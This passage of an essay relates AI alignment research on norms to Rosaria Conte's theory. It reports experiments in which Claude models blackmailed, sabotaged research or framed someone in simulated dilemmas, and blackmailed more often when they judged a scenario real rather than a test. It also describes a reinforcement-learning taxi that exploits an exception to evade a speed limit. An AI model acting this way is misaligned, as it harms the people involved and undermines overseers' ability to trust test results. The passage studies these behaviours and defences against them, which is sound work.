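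According to the remaining premises, some norms, such as confidentiality, should never be violated to benefit the task. To rely on an agent to follow such a norm, we would need evidence of how it behaves when nobody would notice a violation, and tests cannot provide that. Baum and colleagues conclude that developers must make the forbidden actions impossible for the agent. For example, software outside the model could hold every message to an unauthorised recipient until a human approves it.

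They support the argument with an experiment by Lynch and colleagues, in which the model Claude Opus 4 could use blackmail in a simulated company. It did so in 55.1% of runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it concluded that it was being tested.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the reward to the model. A model need not reason by adding up advantages and disadvantages in a single number just because the reward it was trained on does. Baum and colleagues concede that something like a genuine constraint might form inside the network, but reply that training does not select for it and that no behavioural test could confirm it. Their case is therefore stronger as an argument about what developers can know than as one about how models hold norms.

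Castelfranchi would accept part of the diagnosis, since he too refuses to reduce norms to sanctions or to reinforcement learning, but he denies that making an action impossible creates a norm. The two sides are closer in practice, because the human at the gate can still make an exception when norms conflict. If a private message reveals a threat to someone's safety, for example, the human can let the email agent forward it. Waiting for the human causes delay, and the gate works only where software can recognise a violation. Baum and colleagues admit that it may miss a secret paraphrased in an otherwise permitted message. For norms that need case-by-case interpretation, such as those against some forms of manipulation, they think developers may have to rely on something like a good disposition.

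### Teaching a model the reasons

Developers can also train a model on written examples and documents, which involves no rewards or penalties. The AI company Anthropic does this with a constitution that sets out the values it wants its Claude models to have. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) emphasises that the constitution explains the reasons behind the company's intentions.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on reasons carries over to new situations. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it used tools and could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They then trained copies of the model on different material and ran the test again.

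| Training material | Tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is the best evidence that training carries over to different situations, because the model was trained only to advise users facing a dilemma, then tested on dilemmas that it faced itself and could act on. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour, whereas training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs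 cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Improvements from training on such documents also lasted through later reward-based training.

It is less clear that the reasons themselves made the difference. Kutasov and colleagues got answers with more reasoning by instructing the model that wrote them to be transparent, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, so those answers expressed different values as well as more reasons. The quality of the advice mattered too. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit the constitution better, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

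Castelfranchi describes two ways of teaching norms to children. A parent can explain what happens if the child misbehaves, or can refuse to explain and insist that some things are simply not allowed. He considers the second the more radical education in norms because the child learns to obey without having to agree. For Claude, however, examples of good conduct with little explanation worked worse than examples that gave reasons. A model is not a child, but this result gives developers who want good behaviour in unforeseen situations some reason to prefer explanation.

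Baum and colleagues accept that training on documents does not penalise violations, but reply that the low rates still come from tests, where someone would notice a violation. Claude Sonnet 4 cannot have read about this test, because its initial training ended before Anthropic published the test, but it could still have suspected that a dramatic dilemma was a test. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that a score of zero on their tests does not guarantee safety, and that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if later training rewards it. A gate outside the model is therefore safer than training alone when a norm must hold without exception and software can recognise violations. Training on reasons looks better than training on conduct alone if software cannot recognise them.

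Kutasov and colleagues also found that models trained on the constitution answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. This difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. In Conte's terms, a model can have a correct belief about the norms for Claude without having fully adopted them as its own.

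## Where later AI research cites Conte, and for what

Several recent works on AI agents cite Conte, mostly for general points about norms. A citation is better evidence of her influence than a resemblance to her theory, because her terms can describe a language model whose developers have never read her. However, a citation may support only a passing remark.

Ren, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies*, make the most specific use of Conte's work. They built an architecture for agents that run on language models, and cite the 1998 paper, along with a later one by Criado and colleagues, for the point that agents have more autonomy if they can choose whether to comply. (Their reference list gives her co-authors, Castelfranchi and Dignum, as "C. Cristiano" and "D. Frank", so a search by surname could miss the entry.) Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu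 (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, cite *Minding Norms* in their opening sentence, alongside the sociologist Émile Durkheim, for the claim that norms are essential to social order, which many other books on norms would support equally well.

*Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) cites three of Conte's works. It cites the 1998 paper as an example of how researchers formalise norms, *Minding Norms* on how norms emerge, and a 2010 simulation paper on how agents learn and adapt norms. Each time, she is cited in a list with other authors. The bibliography of Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), includes a 2007 paper that Conte co-wrote on an agent architecture for norms, as well as a 1999 paper by Castelfranchi, Dignum and others on agents that can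 deliberately violate norms.

*Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) and *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, a position paper by Montes and colleagues, both treat norms as central to value alignment, but neither cites any of Conte's work. Any similarity to her theory is therefore not evidence of her influence.

### Language-model agents that spread norms

Ren and colleagues call their architecture CRSEC, after its four modules. Three of the modules correspond roughly to steps in Conte's account.

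| Module | What agents do | Nearest step in Conte's account |
|---|---|---|
| Creation and Representation | A few "norm entrepreneurs" write norms that suit their own characters | None |
| Spreading | Agents object when others break their norms, and listeners and onlookers work out what the norm is | Holding others to a norm; norm recognition |
| Evaluation | Agents check a new norm before accepting it, and later merge similar ones | Norm adoption |
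| Compliance | Agents consider their accepted norms when they plan and act | Norm compliance |

CRSEC follows Conte's theory least closely in how agents adopt norms. A CRSEC agent adopts a new norm if it fits the conversation or thought it came from, does not duplicate a norm the agent already has, has been classified correctly by the agent, and does not conflict with a norm the agent has accepted. Conte's adoption rule requires a goal that the norm would serve, but none of CRSEC's checks concerns the agent's reasons for accepting the norm. The check for conflicts also favours whichever norm came first. An agent that had already accepted "people may smoke where they like" would reject a smoking ban, however good the arguments for it.

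The researchers tested CRSEC in Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built for language-model agents. Ten agents, three of them norm entrepreneurs, spent two simulated days around a café. All three entrepreneurs opposed indoor smoking and loud talk, while some other agents liked to smoke in public or speak loudly. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each of the five runs took about a week and cost more than $500.

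One agent, Carlos, was a seasoned smoker. At 9:00 a.m. another customer told him about the harm of smoking indoors, and he apologised and put out his cigarette. At 9:12 he lit another. A norm entrepreneur told him that the café strictly prohibited smoking, and by 9:17 he had stored the norm as his own. The next day he followed it and reminded another smoker of it.

By the end of the second day in all five runs, every agent had accepted and was following the norms against smoking indoors and making noise. Conflicts between agents rose at first and then almost disappeared. A norm of tipping after meals took longer but prevailed in every run. The agents had started out evenly split on tipping, though two of the five supporters were entrepreneurs. Ren and colleagues class tipping as a "descriptive" norm, one that reflects what most people do. A habit that agents also urge on one another is closer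 to a norm in Conte's sense.

These results do not test the freedom for which the paper cites Conte. Ren and colleagues measured success by how many agents accepted and followed the norms, so agents that could not disobey would have scored best. The agents may also have been easy to persuade, because their language models had learned from human text, where objections to indoor smoking are common.

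Thirty human evaluators each followed one agent through its two days and rated its decisions on a seven-point scale, with an average rating of 5.63. Ratings were highest for writing norms and acting on them (about 6.4) and lowest for learning norms by observation and for the four checks (about 5.1). The evaluators also noticed that agents gave most norms an importance between 80 and 100 out of 100. Scores this close together are of little help when two norms conflict, which is when an agent most needs them.

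### Recognising norms in stories and pictures

Unlike EMIL-A, a language model does not need messages sorted by type beforehand. In *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs*, Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield (2024) propose agents that use language models to discover, reason about and conform to norms.

Their example is a robot called Rosie that looks after a child under three. The child asks for a large pair of scissors to cut paper. Rosie queries its language model about whether fetching them would violate a norm, finds that it would violate two, and requests an alternative. It then offers to get the mother's consent and bring safety scissors, and stores what it learned for next time. The three abilities resemble Conte's recognition and compliance, but they do not include deciding whether to accept a norm. If the child announced that robots must always do what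 children say, Rosie would need something like Conte's test of authority to dismiss the rule.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested whether current models recognize norms well enough for such a robot. They chose five familiar norms: knocking before entering a room, not littering, keeping one's place in line, being punctual, and offering a seat to the elderly. Each norm had six stories. In two, someone follows the norm and is either praised or not. In three, someone breaks it and is ignored, gently advised or scolded. In the last, someone scolds both the violator and the bystanders who failed to object. GPT-4o wrote the thirty stories and drew each as a four-panel comic strip. Five models then answered eight questions about every story and every strip, such as what the norm was and whether anyone had broken it.

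On average, the models correctly answered 95% of the questions about texts and 84% of those about pictures. GPT-4o did best, with 98.75% and 92.5%, and Llama 4 Maverick did worst, with 92% and 76.7%. The other three were Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen-2.5VL and Intern-VL3. All five are now old. The test included no Claude model and predates GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so its scores are a poor guide to what the best systems can do today.

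The models had the most trouble with stories in which someone punishes bystanders for not punishing a violation. Their median score was 75% on these stories and about 96% on the other stories about violations. A norm that requires people to enforce another norm is called a *metanorm*. Metanorms matter to Conte's fourth criterion of norm autonomy, holding others to a norm, because an agent that doesn't recognise them may not realise that a group expects it to speak up.

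A high score on this test does not show norm recognition in Conte's sense. The models could name the norm against littering because it appeared many times in their training data, whereas EMIL-A had to learn what a particular group prescribed and did. Stories about an invented norm in an unfamiliar group would have tested that ability. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that developers could use Qwen, the best of the free models, in robots that detect violations and punish the violators, but Qwen got about one in seven questions about pictures wrong, which is too many for that use.

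### Agents that exploit exceptions

An agent can recognise a norm perfectly and still defeat its purpose. Alcaraz trained a simulated taxi by reinforcement learning. The taxi had to respect a speed limit unless it was running late, defined as having a passenger in the evening. In a version where waiting for a passenger carried no penalty, the taxi learned to wait until evening so that it could speed without breaking a rule.

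Alcaraz uses the term *norm avoidance* for cases where an agent formally adheres to a norm but gets around its purpose, for instance by deliberately triggering an exception. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, some people adopted dogs partly because dog owners could go outside. Alcaraz's thesis traces the problem to debates among logicians in the 1990s, not to Conte.

Conte's account does not cover this case. The 1998 paper lists "the norm does not apply" among the reasons for not complying, but does not address who made the norm inapplicable. Her adoption rule may even encourage agents to exploit loopholes, since a driver who respects the speed limit only to keep her licence loses nothing by using an exception. A driver who has internalised the limit has no use for the exception because she wants to drive slowly.

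Alcaraz's definition allows two excuses for using an exception. The first applies when something outside the agent's control suspended the norm and the agent has no compliant way to reach its goal. For example, a car may drive on the pavement if an obstacle blocks the road and there is no detour. The second applies when the agent suspended the norm itself, but only as an unavoidable effect of pursuing another legitimate goal. Suppose a house may buy electricity from the national grid only if it has drawn less than it needs from a shared local pool. The house is avoiding the norm if it draws less in order to stockpile cheap electricity, but it is excused if it draws less because it is sharing with its neighbours. As worded, the definition seems to require both excuses at once, but in Alcaraz's test cases either is enough.

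The remedy changes how the agent chooses among actions. An ordinary learner adds everything up into one score. Alcaraz's agent keeps separate scores and consults them in a fixed order:

violations > non-compliance with norms the agent itself suspended > reward

The agent first keeps only the actions with the fewest expected norm violations. Among those, it keeps the ones that take least advantage of exceptions it is responsible for, meaning exceptions that another available action would have made less likely. Only then does it consider reward. This order prevents the agent from accepting a violation in exchange for any amount of reward, at least for violations that the training can detect.

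Alcaraz compared several versions in six small simulated worlds. An agent that only maximised reward behaved correctly in one world, and one using the basic ordering above did so in four. A version that also looked for compliant detours behaved correctly in five, and the full version, which also excused exceptions that served another goal, did so in all six. Alcaraz built the worlds from the same distinctions as the definition, so the perfect score shows that the method carries out the definition, but not that the definition covers every loophole. The versions that look for detours also need a designer to label the agent's goals in advance, and none of them would catch two agents that suspend norms for each other.

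### Judging norms by values

An agent can respect the purpose of a norm even if the norm is bad, and Conte's theory has no standard for telling good norms from bad ones. Researchers in value alignment have tried to supply one by measuring how well a norm serves a value such as safety.

Barez and Torr treat a norm as something that changes what happens in the world. Without taxes, payday adds a worker's whole salary to her savings, while under a norm of 20% tax it adds only 80% of it. To judge a norm, they look at all the sequences of events that can occur under it and ask whether each step makes things better or worse by the value in question. In simplified notation:

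D(n, v) = average over all paths p of [ (1/|p|) × Σ Rᵥ(before, after) ]

Here n is the norm, v the value, and |p| the number of steps in a path. Rᵥ compares the situation before each step with the one after it, on a scale from −1 to 1. (Barez and Torr once define a positive number as a preference for the earlier situation, but their example uses it for an improvement.)

In that example, a car can be safe, unsafe or in an accident. Under the norm "always drive slowly", the car stays safe, so nothing changes and the norm scores 0 for safety. Under "drive fast when safe", one path goes from safe to unsafe (−0.2) and then to an accident (−0.4), which averages −0.3. The average over all four possible paths is about −0.22, so driving slowly is better for safety.

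Because the formula measures change, a norm that keeps everyone in a terrible situation also scores 0, a flaw the example doesn't show. The formula also treats every path as equally likely, so a freak accident counts as much as an ordinary trip. Barez and Torr acknowledge this simplification and note that nobody has yet tested the formula on real cases.

Even so, a measure of this kind would add to Conte's account. Her adoption rule tests whether following a norm serves the agent's own goals, while Barez and Torr ask what happens when the norm is in force. The answers can differ, as when a shopper sees no benefit to herself in paying for her groceries but would not want to live in a town where nobody paid. An agent that could work out a norm's effects would have grounds to reject one that everyone around it obeys, such as the rule against serving foreigners.

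Whether it rejected that rule would depend on whose preferences it counted. Barez and Torr average preferences over people. Suppose 90 locals each gain slightly from the rule (+0.1) and ten foreigners each lose badly (−0.8). The average is (9 − 8)/100 = +0.01, so the rule counts as aligned with the town's values. Barez and Torr accept that another way of combining preferences, such as an egalitarian one, could change the result.

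Montes and colleagues also judge norms by their outcomes, but they want the agents to write the norms themselves. Human designers choose the values and translate each one into a permanent goal that an agent can satisfy to varying degrees. When someone proposes a norm, each agent predicts how the others would behave under it, scores the expected outcome on every value, and compares the scores with its own priorities. The agents then negotiate. Montes and colleagues expect this approach to adapt better than rules set by a designer, and they cite Elinor Ostrom's finding that communities often manage shared resources more sustainably when they can make their own rules.

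This proposal supplies the good goal that Conte's adoption rule presupposes, since an agent with a permanent goal of safety has a reason to adopt norms that promote safety. But the designers have to find the right goal. Montes and colleagues distrust training on examples of good behaviour because the goal behind the examples stays hidden, possibly even from the designers. An explicit goal is easier to inspect, but it may be a poor translation of the value. Montes and colleagues also admit that the negotiation depends on power. An agent with little power may have to live under norms that serve other agents' values.

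Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, doubts that designers can settle such matters in advance and treats alignment as a social process. The parties to a contract cannot foresee every case, so they rely on laws and customs to fill the gaps. Hadfield thinks an AI system similarly needs to be able to find out what its community would accept. This is close to Conte's picture of an agent that learns norms from others, but Hadfield reached it by studying contracts and institutions, and the similarity alone is not evidence of Conte's influence. Hadfield's approach is also open to the same objection, since a community can accept cruel things.

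Ajmeri and colleagues want both norms and values to be open to revision. They say that a society of people and the software agents that represent them is in *value-norm equilibrium* when people can act on their values and comply with the norms at the same time. When people cannot do both, the organisation can revise the norm, as when it drops a vaccination rule after a pandemic, or people can reconsider their values, with software that detects the conflict and asks them about it. Ajmeri and colleagues propose this as a research agenda and have not yet built such a system.

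Part of the agenda concerns EMIL-I-A agents' difficulty in telling justified violations from ordinary ones. Ajmeri and colleagues suggest that agents could break norms in low-risk ways and give their reasons, so that the organisation learns where a norm fits badly. They also call for measures that separate compliance out of conviction from compliance out of fear. This is one of Conte's central distinctions, though they do not credit her with it.

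Equilibrium does not guarantee good norms either. If the shopkeepers came to value keeping foreigners out, their values would match their norm, and only the foreigners would still be in conflict with it. Ajmeri and colleagues want their measures to account for minority values, but they leave open how much weight a minority should get.
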